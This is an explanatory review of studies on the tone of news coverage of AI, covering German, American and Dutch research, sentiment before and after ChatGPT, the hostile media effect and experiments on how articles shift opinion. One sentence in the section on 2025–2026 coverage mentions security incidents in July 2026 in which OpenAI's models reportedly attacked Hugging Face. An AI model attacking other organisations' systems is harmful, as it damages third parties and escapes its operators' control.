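German studies show how much the result depends on the method. *Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Rana, Roemer and colleagues, 2024) used a word list to score 2,240 articles about AI and algorithms from a tabloid, a national broadsheet and a regional newspaper, nearly all from before ChatGPT. It rated about 86% of them positive, 12% negative and only 1.5% neutral, which suggests that an article needed only slightly more pleasant words than unpleasant ones to count as positive. The four researchers each compared ten articles with their scores and found that they nearly always matched, but forty articles is a small sample of the total.

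Rana and colleagues also describe other German counts with much less positive results. A media-monitoring company that covered 3,000 publications reported that 35% of articles were positive and 17% negative in 2021. A digital industry association found that positive and negative newspaper articles were roughly balanced between 2019 and 2022. The positive share is uncertain, but none of these counts shows mostly negative coverage.

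American studies also suggest that coverage in the 2010s leaned positive, though they offer some support for the claim that the press was hostile. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analysed five newspapers, including *USA Today* and the *New York Post*, from 2009 to 2018. Articles discussed AI's benefits more often than its risks but described the risks more specifically. That could matter because "a self-driving car killed a pedestrian" is easier for readers to remember than "AI will transform transport". Obozintsev's University of Delaware thesis covered three newspapers and a cable news network and found most stories positive. But one of the two most common storylines was "Pandora's box", in which scientists release something they can't control.

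Coverage of AI also has to be compared with coverage of other subjects, because journalists report bad news about most things. *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* found that headlines on all subjects in popular American outlets became more negative between 2000 and 2019, and that more of them expressed fear. *The New York Times*'s coverage of AI remained mostly optimistic through most of that period. The two measures are too different to compare directly, but they give no sign that journalists covered AI more negatively than other subjects. If anything, AI coverage seems to have been more positive than average.

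### The last year before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines 208 articles with AI as a central topic from *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The articles ran from July 2021 to June 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Three trained graduate students recorded whether each article put more weight on AI's benefits or its costs, and their agreement was good, with alphas generally above 0.80. This measures stance more closely than a sentiment score does, because the coders looked only for good and bad things about AI.

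Of the articles, 46% gave more weight to AI's benefits, 37% gave more weight to its drawbacks, and the rest gave neither more weight. The lead for benefits depends entirely on *The Wall Street Journal*, which supplied almost half the sample.

| Newspaper | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Washington Post* | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| *The New York Times* | 60 | 43% | 38% |
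| *The Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 27% | 58% |
| All three | 208 | 37% | 46% |
| The *Post* and the *Times* only | 108 | 46% | 34% |

The *Post*'s AI coverage in 2021 could fairly be called critical, but the *Journal*'s could not. This split follows a political pattern. Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023) describes a larger comparison, by Yi and colleagues, of outlets that the ratings company AllSides classes as liberal or conservative. It found the left-leaning outlets more critical of AI, as Vicsek and colleagues note. General negativity doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the study of headlines on all subjects found right-leaning outlets more negative in every year from 2000 to 2019.

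The *Times*'s coverage of AI appears to have become less favorable since the years Fast and Horvitz studied, when optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by at least two to one. The two studies addressed different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain. Another sign of a shift before ChatGPT is an automated analysis of the *Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, cited by Xian and colleagues, that found an increasingly critical tone.

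Even the critical articles of 2021 and 2022 gave readers little reason to fear killer robots like those in *The Terminator*. The most common complaint, in 53% of all the articles, was about AI's technical shortcomings. About a quarter raised bias or inequality, and a similar share raised power and regulation. Only five of the 208 mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Far more articles expressed disappointment that AI had fallen short of its promises than made grand claims for it.

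The evidence against the claim that the press was hostile is therefore strongest up to about 2018. For the early 2020s, the answer depends on the newspaper. Coverage after ChatGPT is a separate question, and *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) describes "entrenched negativity" in North American news. There is also a large gap in the evidence on television and popular websites. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that most of the public gets its news from free sites, not from the paywalled newspapers that researchers prefer to study.

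### Who supplied the story

Coverage was favourable partly because AI companies supplied so much of it. Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre, reviews the evidence in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. In the institute's 2018 study of British news, nearly 60% of AI articles concerned an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the individual sources, almost twice the share from universities. Canadian researchers found that their country's established media covered AI mainly as business news and quoted very few critics. Nielsen also cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, in which most of the 30 studies reported "largely positive evaluations" of AI in the media.

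Vicsek and colleagues measured how an article's tone varied with the people it quoted. They recorded whether each source had a stake in the AI product under discussion, counting both company staff and university researchers who were building a system as having one. Of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake, 71% mostly emphasised benefits, compared with 46% of the 115 articles that also quoted others. Of the 41 articles that quoted nobody with a stake, 12% mostly emphasised benefits and 71% mostly emphasised costs.

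The subject of an article affects both its tone and who is quoted in it. A reporter covering a new product calls the company that made it, while a reporter covering a wrongful arrest calls lawyers and civil rights groups. Those two articles would differ in tone whoever the reporters quoted. Developers may sometimes have talked journalists into writing favourable articles, but the fact that a favourable article quotes developers doesn't prove that they did.

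Journalists could also be critical without quoting a critic. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 21% still emphasised drawbacks, because the journalists added their own objections. This happened in 38% of such articles in *The New York Times* and 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*. A developer who was the only person quoted in a *Times* article might well be annoyed to find it mostly about the product's faults. Such experiences could help explain why people in the industry thought the press was against them.

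### Do AI researchers see hostility that isn't there?

Many computer scientists and technologists thought the press was hostile to AI. Nielsen writes that they complained in private about relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, publicly called AI coverage "sensationalised crap". If most of the coverage was favourable, hostile media perception is an obvious possible explanation for such complaints.

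The classic evidence for the hostile media effect is an experiment that Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1985. They showed Stanford students American television news about the 1982 massacre in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, which a Lebanese militia allied with Israel had carried out. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favour. Each group also expected the reports to turn neutral viewers against its side. Since everyone watched the same footage, the difference must have come from the viewers.

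Later researchers repeated the finding with many other disputes. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Glenn Hansen and Hyunjung Kim combined the results of 34 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.3 between the side people took and the bias they saw. This moderate effect is enough to make an executive's impression of the press unreliable, but it is far too small to mean that every complaint about coverage is imaginary.

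If the effect applies to AI, enthusiasts should find the coverage too negative and critics should find it too positive. Critics do complain that it is too positive. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, wrote that news organisations "hype stuff up" whenever AI is booming. But complaints from both sides don't prove that both are biased. Gebru may be right, since the British and Canadian studies support that description.

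The best evidence on AI researchers' views comes from *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* (Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick, 2020), based on 2019 interviews with 18 British and Canadian academics who used AI to study public health. The interviews were meant to be about research ethics, but 13 of the 18 talked about exaggeration in public portrayals of AI. One said that people reported on AI "as though . . . it's from the films". Others described stories about robots giving orders or replacing doctors.

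The researchers then collected 90 articles about AI in health published in British and Canadian newspapers from July 2018 to July 2019. Of these, 78 (86.7%) were positive, eight were balanced and four were negative. An article counted as positive if it described benefits and left out the drawbacks or mentioned them only briefly. Many of the articles overstated the science. Fifty described AI's abilities without a qualifying word such as "possibly" or "could", and some reported early research as if doctors could already use it.

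Hostile media perception could explain why researchers complained of scare stories when only 4% of the articles about their field were negative, but it does not explain why they also complained of hype. People with this bias should see favourable coverage as neutral or hostile, not as too kind to their own side. Yet the interviewees said that journalists exaggerated the good AI would do, and some worried that doctors would trust it too much as a result. The 90 articles support the complaint about exaggeration.

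The interviewees weren't typical partisans, either. Nearly all of them regarded AI as another research tool, and some said it was little more than statistics with a new name. People with that view of their work may object to any dramatic story about it, whether hopeful or frightening. Hostile media perception might explain why they overestimated the number of threatening stories, but it doesn't explain the rest of what they said.

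Samuel and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the overestimate: the interviewees were thinking of AI news in general, while the 90 articles were only about health, where coverage of AI is likely to be most positive. Nobody asked the interviewees to rate those articles. The sample was also small and partly self-selected. Only 10 of the 58 British researchers invited took part, and people annoyed by the coverage may have been more willing to talk. A direct test would repeat the Beirut experiment with AI articles, giving the same ones to AI researchers, critics of AI and people with no strong views, and asking each group which way the articles lean.

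## Has AI news turned negative since ChatGPT?

AI news contained more talk of danger after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Studies differ on whether it also became negative overall, mostly because researchers counted different things in different outlets. In North America, the best available comparison suggests that newspapers were less negative about AI than about other subjects, at least until September 2024. Coverage seems to have become more negative in 2026, but the only figures for that year come from a commercial media monitor.

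### Three counts that seem to disagree

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund concluded that the press became "much more alarmist" after ChatGPT's launch. Xian and colleagues described coverage from the same months and several earlier years as neutral to positive. In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!* (2025), Jim Samuel, Khanna and colleagues argued that fearful headlines were feeding an irrational fear of AI. An earlier version of their study, *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), gives the detailed figures.

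| Study | Material | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles from 18 free news sites, June 2022 to May 2023 | Danger words in sentences that mention AI | Articles with danger words rose from 37.7% to 44.8% |
| Xian and colleagues | 24,827 articles from 703 outlets, January 2018 to November 2023 | Sentiment of each article | 66% neutral, 28% positive, 6% negative |
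| Jim Samuel and colleagues | 67,091 headlines, November 2020 to February 2024 | Sentiment of each headline, and fear in a sample of 12,000 | 60% positive, 40% negative; 10.7% of the sample frightening |

All three results could be correct. An article about a bank's new AI tool for catching fraudsters can be positive and contain a danger word without frightening readers.

### What changed when ChatGPT arrived

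Ryazanov and colleagues chose popular, free news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. Their sample averages 132 articles about AI per month before ChatGPT's launch and 842 per month after it.

The researchers took the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI and used a program to identify the kind of situation each word evokes. "Warns", for example, evokes someone alerting someone else to a threat. (Linguists call these situations semantic frames, which are much narrower than the storylines that communication scholars call frames.) The researchers then picked out the situations related to danger, such as warnings, risks, theft, weapons and killing.

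The share of articles with at least one situation identified as danger rose by about 7 percentage points after ChatGPT's launch. Part of that rise could be an artefact, because articles also mentioned AI a third more often after the launch, and an article with more sentences about AI has more chances to contain a danger word. Measuring danger as a share of all the situations the program identified avoids this problem. That share rose from 1.76% to 2.19%, an increase of about a quarter.

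These counts don't distinguish between AI as the danger and AI as the remedy. Two people therefore read 200 danger sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Combining these averages with the figures for danger situations gives a rough idea of the total change:

- before the launch, 1.76% × 33% = 0.58%
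- after the launch, 2.19% × 66% = 1.45%

After ChatGPT, passages that present AI as a danger became about two and a half times as common relative to everything else in sentences about AI. This is the best evidence that coverage became more critical.

The new dangers were mostly mundane, and many of the later danger sentences were about fraud, abuse, fake emails or cheating at school. The share describing vague threats with no stated cause also roughly doubled, to almost 30%. But artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do a wide range of tasks as well as a person, came up in about 1.9% of articles in both periods. That share would probably have grown if stories about machines taking over had driven the change.

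The increase in AI articles may have mattered more to readers than the change in tone. In the sample, about 50 AI articles a month contained danger words before the launch (37.7% of 132), compared with about 377 a month after it (44.8% of 842). A casual news reader would have come across more than seven times as many, which could easily give the impression that the press had turned against AI, even though most AI articles still contained no danger words.

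The two periods also differ in their mix of outlets. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles date from before the launch, and the Indian sites had published very little about AI until then. Some of the increase could therefore come from outlets that were new to the subject. The researchers didn't do the same count for hopeful language, which may have increased too. Jain and Ranganathan found that both positive and negative sentiment in technology news rose after 2022.

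### Outlets, headlines and fear

Xian and colleagues probably found a milder tone partly because their collection includes many press releases. The press-release services PR Newswire and Business Wire supplied 3,076 of the 24,827 articles, about one in eight. National American outlets supplied only about 1,000, and these were the least positive. On a scale from −1 to 1, they scored 0.15 lower than the group of local and specialised American outlets that included the press releases.

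Articles about business and new products were the most positive, while those about regulation and security were neutral or slightly negative. The classifier was trained on tweets, whose writers often state their feelings openly, so it may have rated ordinary news prose as neutral by comparison.

Quality newspapers seem more critical. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* examined one leading newspaper each in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023, and found their AI coverage more critical than previously assumed.

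Jim Samuel and colleagues got the 40% negative figure for headlines from a program that could label each one only "positive" or "negative", so even a headline announcing the date of a conference had to get one of those labels. Splitting the neutral articles in Xian's results evenly between the two labels would give 61% positive and 39% negative, almost the same as the headline figures. The match is partly luck, but it shows that the lack of a neutral category could explain the whole difference between the two sets of results.

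Headlines may still be harsher than their articles. *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* cites research in which articles often toned down or contradicted their headlines. None of the three studies used the same method to score the headlines and full texts of the same articles, so the size of any difference is unknown.

In the headline study, human annotators marked 1,284 of 12,000 randomly chosen headlines as causing fear, worry, anxiety or concern, which is the study's most useful figure. They applied this rule generously, marking a headline about OpenAI's plan to create AI "as smart as humans". The researchers also listed "AI ethics" and "responsible AI" among the phrases that promote fear. Almost nine in ten headlines still didn't qualify, which is hard to reconcile with the alarm in the paper's conclusions.

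Jim Samuel and colleagues reply that a small dose of fear can do great harm, like a pinch of cyanide in a large bowl of rice. Counting headlines can't test that claim, because it is about the effect on readers. The researchers also acknowledge that their hand-labelled sample wasn't designed to track fear over time, so it can't show whether frightening headlines became more common after ChatGPT.

### A slow decline in tone

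In *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis from the University of Vienna, Paluch (2026) looked for a longer trend in 14,752 articles published by 14 American outlets between 2018 and 2024. Paluch used word lists to measure how pleasant the language was and whether words about the future leaned towards opportunity or threat.

Tone fell by 0.031 standard deviations a year, while language about the future became more hopeful by 0.026. Paluch had predicted that both scores would rise. A standard deviation measures how much articles typically differ from the average. Over seven years, the fall in tone adds up to about 0.22 standard deviations, which would move a typical article from the middle of the range to about the 41st percentile. Few readers would notice a change of that size.

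The tone of AI news can worsen while hope about the future grows, because the same article can contain both unpleasant language and hope. Tone declined at a similar rate in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, but most of the increase in hope came from centrist outlets.

Paluch found no overall break in either trend at ChatGPT's launch. The test compared only the 30 days before the launch with the 30 days after, so it ended in December 2022. Coverage of AI companies' products surged in February 2023, when Google and Microsoft announced their own chatbots, so the test may have missed most of the reaction. Paluch also searched only for the phrase "artificial intelligence", which could have missed some of the change after 2022.

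Even if AI news has become more negative, the change might have little to do with AI. *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* covers 23 million headlines on all subjects from 47 American outlets between 2000 and 2019. According to Big Think, the share expressing fear rose by 150% over that period and the share expressing anger by 104%. The average headline went from slightly positive to negative in 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that outlets tracked their readers and learned that negative headlines attract more clicks.

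Those data overlap with Paluch's only in 2018 and 2019. But if the general decline continued, AI news could have become more negative even if journalists' views of AI hadn't changed.

### AI news compared with other news

*The Many Morals of AI* comes closest to a proper test because it has a baseline. Piper and Pearman searched 12 English-language outlets for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" between January 2022 and early September 2024. They found 48,201 articles and kept the 8,924 that had AI as a central topic. For comparison, they randomly selected 4,000 of the remaining articles, 1,000 from each of four regions.

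Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated every article as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers wrote eight versions of the prompt and picked one at random for each article, so that no single wording would decide the result. They used a statistical model to predict the share of negative articles in each region, allowing for differences between prompts and between the two language models.

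| Region | AI articles rated negative | Comparison articles rated negative |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| Middle East | 14.7% | about 22% |
| India | about 14% | 14.9% |
| China | 12.8% | 24.5% |

(The approximate figures follow from the paper's published coefficients.)

The four North American newspapers were *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and Canada's *The Globe and Mail*. They were more than twice as likely to be negative about AI as outlets elsewhere, but they were even more negative in the comparison articles. This counts against the idea that they singled out AI.

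The complaint has some support in North America, however. The coefficients imply that only about 25% of AI articles there were positive, so negative ones outnumbered them. In the other regions, more than half were positive. The North American comparison articles were slightly more likely to be positive, at about 29%. Journalists there seem to have covered AI more neutrally, but not more positively, than other subjects.

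Tone also varied by industry. North American articles were most negative when they involved politics, and relatively negative about entertainment, the media and law. They were generally more positive about healthcare, finance, retail and computer chips. Journalists may judge AI more harshly when it threatens their own trade, but copyright disputes also gave them plenty of bad news to report.

The comparison articles used as the baseline are not a random sample of all news. They all matched the search for AI, either because they mentioned it in passing or by accident, like stories about Air India. The question in the prompts printed in the appendix is also a problem, because it is about how the story represents AI, not how negative the story is as a whole. That makes little sense for an article about a budget dispute that mentions AI once.

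Piper and Pearman interpret the ratings as the sentiment of the whole article, and the language models may have rated the whole article. A comparison with human ratings could have shown whether they did, but the paper reports human checks only for its topic filter and keywords.

Those keywords come from a separate part of the study, in which the researchers had the language models state the moral of each story and reduce it to a few words. They counted a moral as cautionary if it included any of 13 keywords, such as "risk", "safety" or "accountability". North American AI articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to have a cautionary moral. When the researchers held sentiment constant, in effect comparing articles with the same rating, the gap fell to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points whichever newspaper they left out.

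Piper and Pearman take this as a sign that North American caution about AI is largely part of a broader habit of negative reporting. The smaller gap is weak evidence for that. If the ratings measure attitudes to AI, as the prompts suggest, articles that present AI badly will contain more warnings about it, so holding those attitudes constant would remove much of what critics of the press complain about. The high share of negative articles in the comparison group is better evidence of a general habit, despite its flaws.

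The regional difference fits earlier research. According to Piper and Pearman, a 2025 study of 12 countries by Ittefaq and colleagues also found that North American news was more negative than news elsewhere. Neither result shows which region's coverage is fairer. For example, one of the two outlets representing China is the state-run *China Daily*.

The baseline study treats January 2022 to September 2024 as a single period, so it can't show whether coverage of AI became more negative after ChatGPT.

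### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

Academic research lags behind the news. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analyzes 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. The figures for 2026 come from CARMA, a company that sells media analysis to businesses. In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) reports CARMA's results for 6,006 articles published between January and June 2026 in 500 major outlets worldwide.

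| CARMA's rating | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 57% | 47% |
| Negative | 13% | 28% |
| Neither | 30% | 25% |

The share of negative articles more than doubled, though positive articles remained much more common. Sanchis links the change to stories about cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits, job losses and the use of AI in war. Coverage of military AI rose sharply after a conflict broke out between the United States and Iran. Autonomous weapons made up only 6% of the coverage of AI's role in defence, while national security and competition between countries made up 41%.

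The direction of the change is believable, since there was plenty of bad news to report, but its size is uncertain because some of it could come from countries added to the study. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that CARMA's 2025 study used data from 37 markets and the 2026 study covers 45.

The way coders rated articles may also have changed. CARMA divides articles that are neither positive nor negative into "factual" and "balanced". One of these categories fell by about half between the two periods while the other tripled, which could mean that coders began to distinguish between them differently. CARMA's list of study parameters includes no measure of how well the coders agreed. Another of its measures changed much less, as risks rose from 28% to 33% of all mentions of AI's risks and opportunities.

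CARMA's data end just before the security incidents of summer 2026, which began in July when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Those incidents probably made coverage more negative, but that wouldn't show that journalists had become hostile, because even an accurate report of an attack is counted as negative. *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* proposes that future studies separate justified warnings from hype, which none of these counts does.

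## Does news coverage change how people feel about AI?

News articles can change people's opinions of AI, at least for a few minutes after reading. The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. Dutch researchers followed the same people through most of 2023 and found that the tone of the news in the outlets those people used had no measurable effect on their opinion of ChatGPT.

### Dutch readers and ChatGPT

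Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, looked for signs that the Dutch press was starting a moral panic about ChatGPT. Sociologists use that term for a burst of hostile public debate that exaggerates a threat. The researchers used linkage analysis, which joins people's survey answers to the measured content of the outlets they use. *Linking survey and media content data* calls such designs the state of the art in research on media effects, but one with "a long list of challenges and choices".

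Dubèl and colleagues collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT that 11 Dutch news outlets published between January and October 2023. They machine-translated every sentence naming ChatGPT into English, and a classifier labelled each one positive, neutral or negative towards ChatGPT. An article's tone was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones, so it could range from −1 to 1. The classifier agreed fairly well with a human coder on 100 sentences (alpha = 0.78). Dutch sentiment word lists did far worse on economic news.

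The researchers also surveyed the same people four times in 2023. They asked whether people had heard of ChatGPT and, if so, whether it would make society worse (1) or better (7). The analysis included 1,212 people in the first of these surveys and 750 in the last. In an earlier survey, they had asked how many days a week people used each outlet.

They then gave each person an exposure score for the four weeks before each survey:

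tone exposure = sum over all outlets of (days used per week × number of ChatGPT articles × average tone).

Here is the calculation for an invented reader of two outlets.

| Outlet | Days per week | Articles | Average tone | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 5 | 12 | +0.10 | 5 × 12 × 0.10 = +6 |
| News site | 2 | 20 | −0.20 | 2 × 20 × (−0.20) = −8 |

The total is −2, so this reader's exposure was slightly negative, even though they read the friendlier outlet on more days. Without tone, the amount of exposure is 5 × 12 + 2 × 20 = 100. The researchers used the logarithm of this amount (about 4.6 here) to keep a few very heavy readers from dominating the results.

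A tone score near zero could mean that someone reads no news or that they read a lot of both praise and criticism. Dubèl and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their main test of tone by calculating separate scores for positive, neutral and negative news.

More exposure to news coverage of ChatGPT helped people learn that it existed. Awareness rose from 56% in early 2023 to 88% that autumn, and people whose news outlets wrote more about ChatGPT tended to hear of it sooner. Among people who had not heard of it by one survey, the researchers' model predicts that 45% of those with low exposure (one standard deviation below average) would have heard of it by the next, compared with 54% of those with high exposure (one standard deviation above). The model allows for age, education, television news and attitudes to technology, but keen news readers may also hear about new things in other ways.

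The tone of news coverage had no measurable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. Opinion was 0.01 standard deviations lower for each extra standard deviation of negative news, and 0.04 higher for each extra standard deviation of positive news. Given the margins of error, the results are hard to reconcile with an effect much larger than 0.13 points on the seven-point scale in either direction.

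The model also shows opinion becoming slightly more positive over time. The average answer was 3.58 in the winter, 3.32 in the spring, 3.54 in the summer and 3.59 in the autumn, always a little below the neutral point of 4. The improvement was therefore mostly a recovery from the spring dip. The people answering also changed, as some dropped out and others heard of ChatGPT for the first time.

### What the Dutch result leaves open

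Dubèl and colleagues point out that they couldn't test how the press affects people during a moral panic, because they found no panic. The tone of the coverage stayed stable, and the share of negative sentences fell. Their study therefore doesn't show how people would respond to a long run of hostile coverage.

The method also relies on differences between outlets. If every outlet reported the same alarming story in the same week and every reader became more worried, the model would attribute the change to the date rather than the news. The dip in spring 2023 could be an example, since OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and an open letter was calling for a pause in AI development.

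The test of tone also leaves out first impressions. The researchers measured change by comparing each person's answer with their previous one, so they could not explain the first opinion anyone gave. News may have its greatest influence when someone who has never heard of ChatGPT reads an article about it.

Errors in measuring exposure also make real effects look smaller. The researchers asked about outlet use only once, and someone who reads a newspaper five days a week may still skip every article about ChatGPT. Zeppelin Universität's *Neue Publikation in der Communication Methods and Measures* (2019) presents a meta-analysis by Michael Scharkow, who put the reliability of adults' reports of their own media use at 0.72. A reliability of 1 would mean no random error. In the simplest case,

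measured effect = true effect × reliability of the exposure score.

A true effect of 0.10 would then appear as 0.072. Skipped articles and the classifier's mistakes lower the reliability further. If it were 0.4 (an invented figure), the same effect would appear as 0.04. Dubèl and colleagues found an effect of that size for positive news and could not distinguish it from zero. Their study is therefore much better evidence against a large effect than against a small one, since a true effect of 0.5 would still have appeared as 0.2 even at that reliability. The matching figures do not show that positive news had an effect.

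The researchers analysed only text from newspapers and news sites. They recorded how often people watched television news, but not how those programmes covered ChatGPT. Their participants came from one country and belonged to an online panel, whose members may be more open to technology than other people. An average effect near zero could also hide opposite effects in different groups. According to *In AI We Trust* (2025), the link between Americans' media use and their trust in those who manage AI differs between liberals and conservatives.

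Comparing trends in news and opinion can't isolate the effect of coverage in the two cases below, because so much else changed over the same periods. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found that people in Switzerland accepted AI less in 2023 than in 2022. The researchers suggested that news stories about chatbots' errors and biases had contributed, but they didn't measure which stories their respondents saw. Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds* (2026) reports CARMA figures showing that public trust in AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 30% in 2026, while signs of trust in AI in media coverage fell from 35% to 26%.

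### Television and worry about the 2024 election

*The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) found a link between news and worry about AI in the United States. In August 2023, the researchers asked 1,000 adults how concerned they were that AI could spread misinformation during the 2024 presidential election, and 83.4% were somewhat or very concerned.

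People who got news about AI from television were more likely to be concerned, with an odds ratio of 1.47. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If 80% of people who don't get AI news from television are concerned, their odds are 80 ÷ 20 = 4. Multiplying by 1.47 gives odds of 5.88, or about 85%. The difference would then be about 5 percentage points, with a margin of error from less than 1 point to about 9.

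The link with concern may not be specific to television. The estimate for print was nearly as large, but too uncertain to be statistically significant. People who came across AI news more often, from any source, were also more likely to be concerned. Each step up a seven-point scale, from "never" to "several times an hour", was associated with 28% higher odds of concern.

None of this shows that the news caused the concern. People may watch more news because they worry about elections. Those who got AI news from television were also older than the other respondents, and the link between news and concern was strongest among people aged 65 and over. Yan and colleagues didn't measure how television covered AI, and they acknowledge that age and other factors could explain part of the pattern.

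Another problem is that they counted "don't know" as "not concerned". Those answers came from 7.1% of the sample and made up more than two-fifths of the "not concerned" group. People who rarely see news about AI are probably more likely to have no opinion on it. Part of the link could therefore be explained by news leading people to form an opinion, which would fit the Dutch finding on awareness.

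The question was also narrower than fear of AI in general, since someone can worry about fake election videos and still welcome AI in hospitals. More news does not always go with more negative views. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans in a 2020 panel who followed technology news became more supportive of AI.

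### What a single article can do

In an experiment from May 2024, published in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025, about 3,000 American adults read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some were then randomly assigned to read a mock news article of just over 400 words. One version promised better healthcare, education, public safety and work. The other covered the same subjects but warned of errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write. Random assignment rules out age and existing worries as explanations for differences between the groups.

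The table compares each group's answers, on seven-point scales, with those of people who read only the definition.

| Question | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, healthcare, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Is federal regulation of AI important? | No clear change | +0.21 |
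| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No clear change | +0.31 |

Support for developing AI also rose after the benefits article and fell after the risks article. On the first two questions, the risks article had at least twice the effect of the benefits article. That could mean bad news about AI influences people more than good news, or just that this warning was more persuasive.

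These effects are large for a few minutes' reading, but the study's design made large effects more likely. Participants answered the first question soon after reading, and it covered the same subjects as the articles, so some may have repeated what they had just read. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, although many people skim real news. The removals may also have left the groups slightly different, because nobody in the group without an article could be removed for skimming.

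Shorter messages seem to have less effect. In an earlier experiment, 58% of people who saw no message supported developing AI. Support was 59% among those who read one sentence about its benefits and 55% among those who read one warning that it could end humanity.

Messages can also change opinions on a single aspect of AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested how 2,142 Americans responded to messages about AI's environmental impact. Positive messages made people more optimistic about that impact and less supportive of regulation.

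### How both results can be true

The American experiment measured the effect on people just after they read an article they had not chosen. The Dutch researchers compared people whose usual outlets differed somewhat in tone, often weeks after they had read anything about ChatGPT. An effect could easily appear in the first kind of study but not in the second.

Suppose that the risks article lowers opinion by 0.67 points and that the effect halves every week (an invented rate). After two weeks, 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.17 points would remain. If readers of gloomier outlets had each read one more such article than other people two weeks before a survey, the survey would show a difference of 0.17 × 0.4 = 0.07 points, using the reliability of 0.4 assumed earlier. Dubèl and colleagues could not have distinguished that difference from zero.

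Ordinary news also offers more variety than the experiment did. Someone who reads a warning about surveillance may later read about a better cancer test, which may undo some of the warning's effect. People also choose their news, and those who choose gloomy articles may already think so poorly of AI that one more article makes little difference.

Both studies could have missed an effect that builds up over years. The experiment is good evidence that frightening coverage can make people more negative about AI for a short time. It can't show that coverage explains the level of worry in the polls, and the Dutch results make it less likely that differences in tone have a large effect.

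### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Experiments have also tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as biased decisions and job losses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run online with 10,800 people in total.

The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to see either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in how they were written.

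Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. After the first experiment, the researchers realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so they added separate questions about each.

Reading the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This gives some support to David Sacks's complaint that warnings of extinction influence the public, but it shows that influence only in people who have just read several of them.

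The next table shows what the same headlines did to ratings of immediate harms. If they had distracted people, the numbers would be negative.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's ability to cause them | 1–10 | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 |
| How likely they are | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
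| How much they would matter | 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the seven estimates is negative. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the first estimate, +0.18, was clearly significant. If anything, reading about extinction made those participants think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm.

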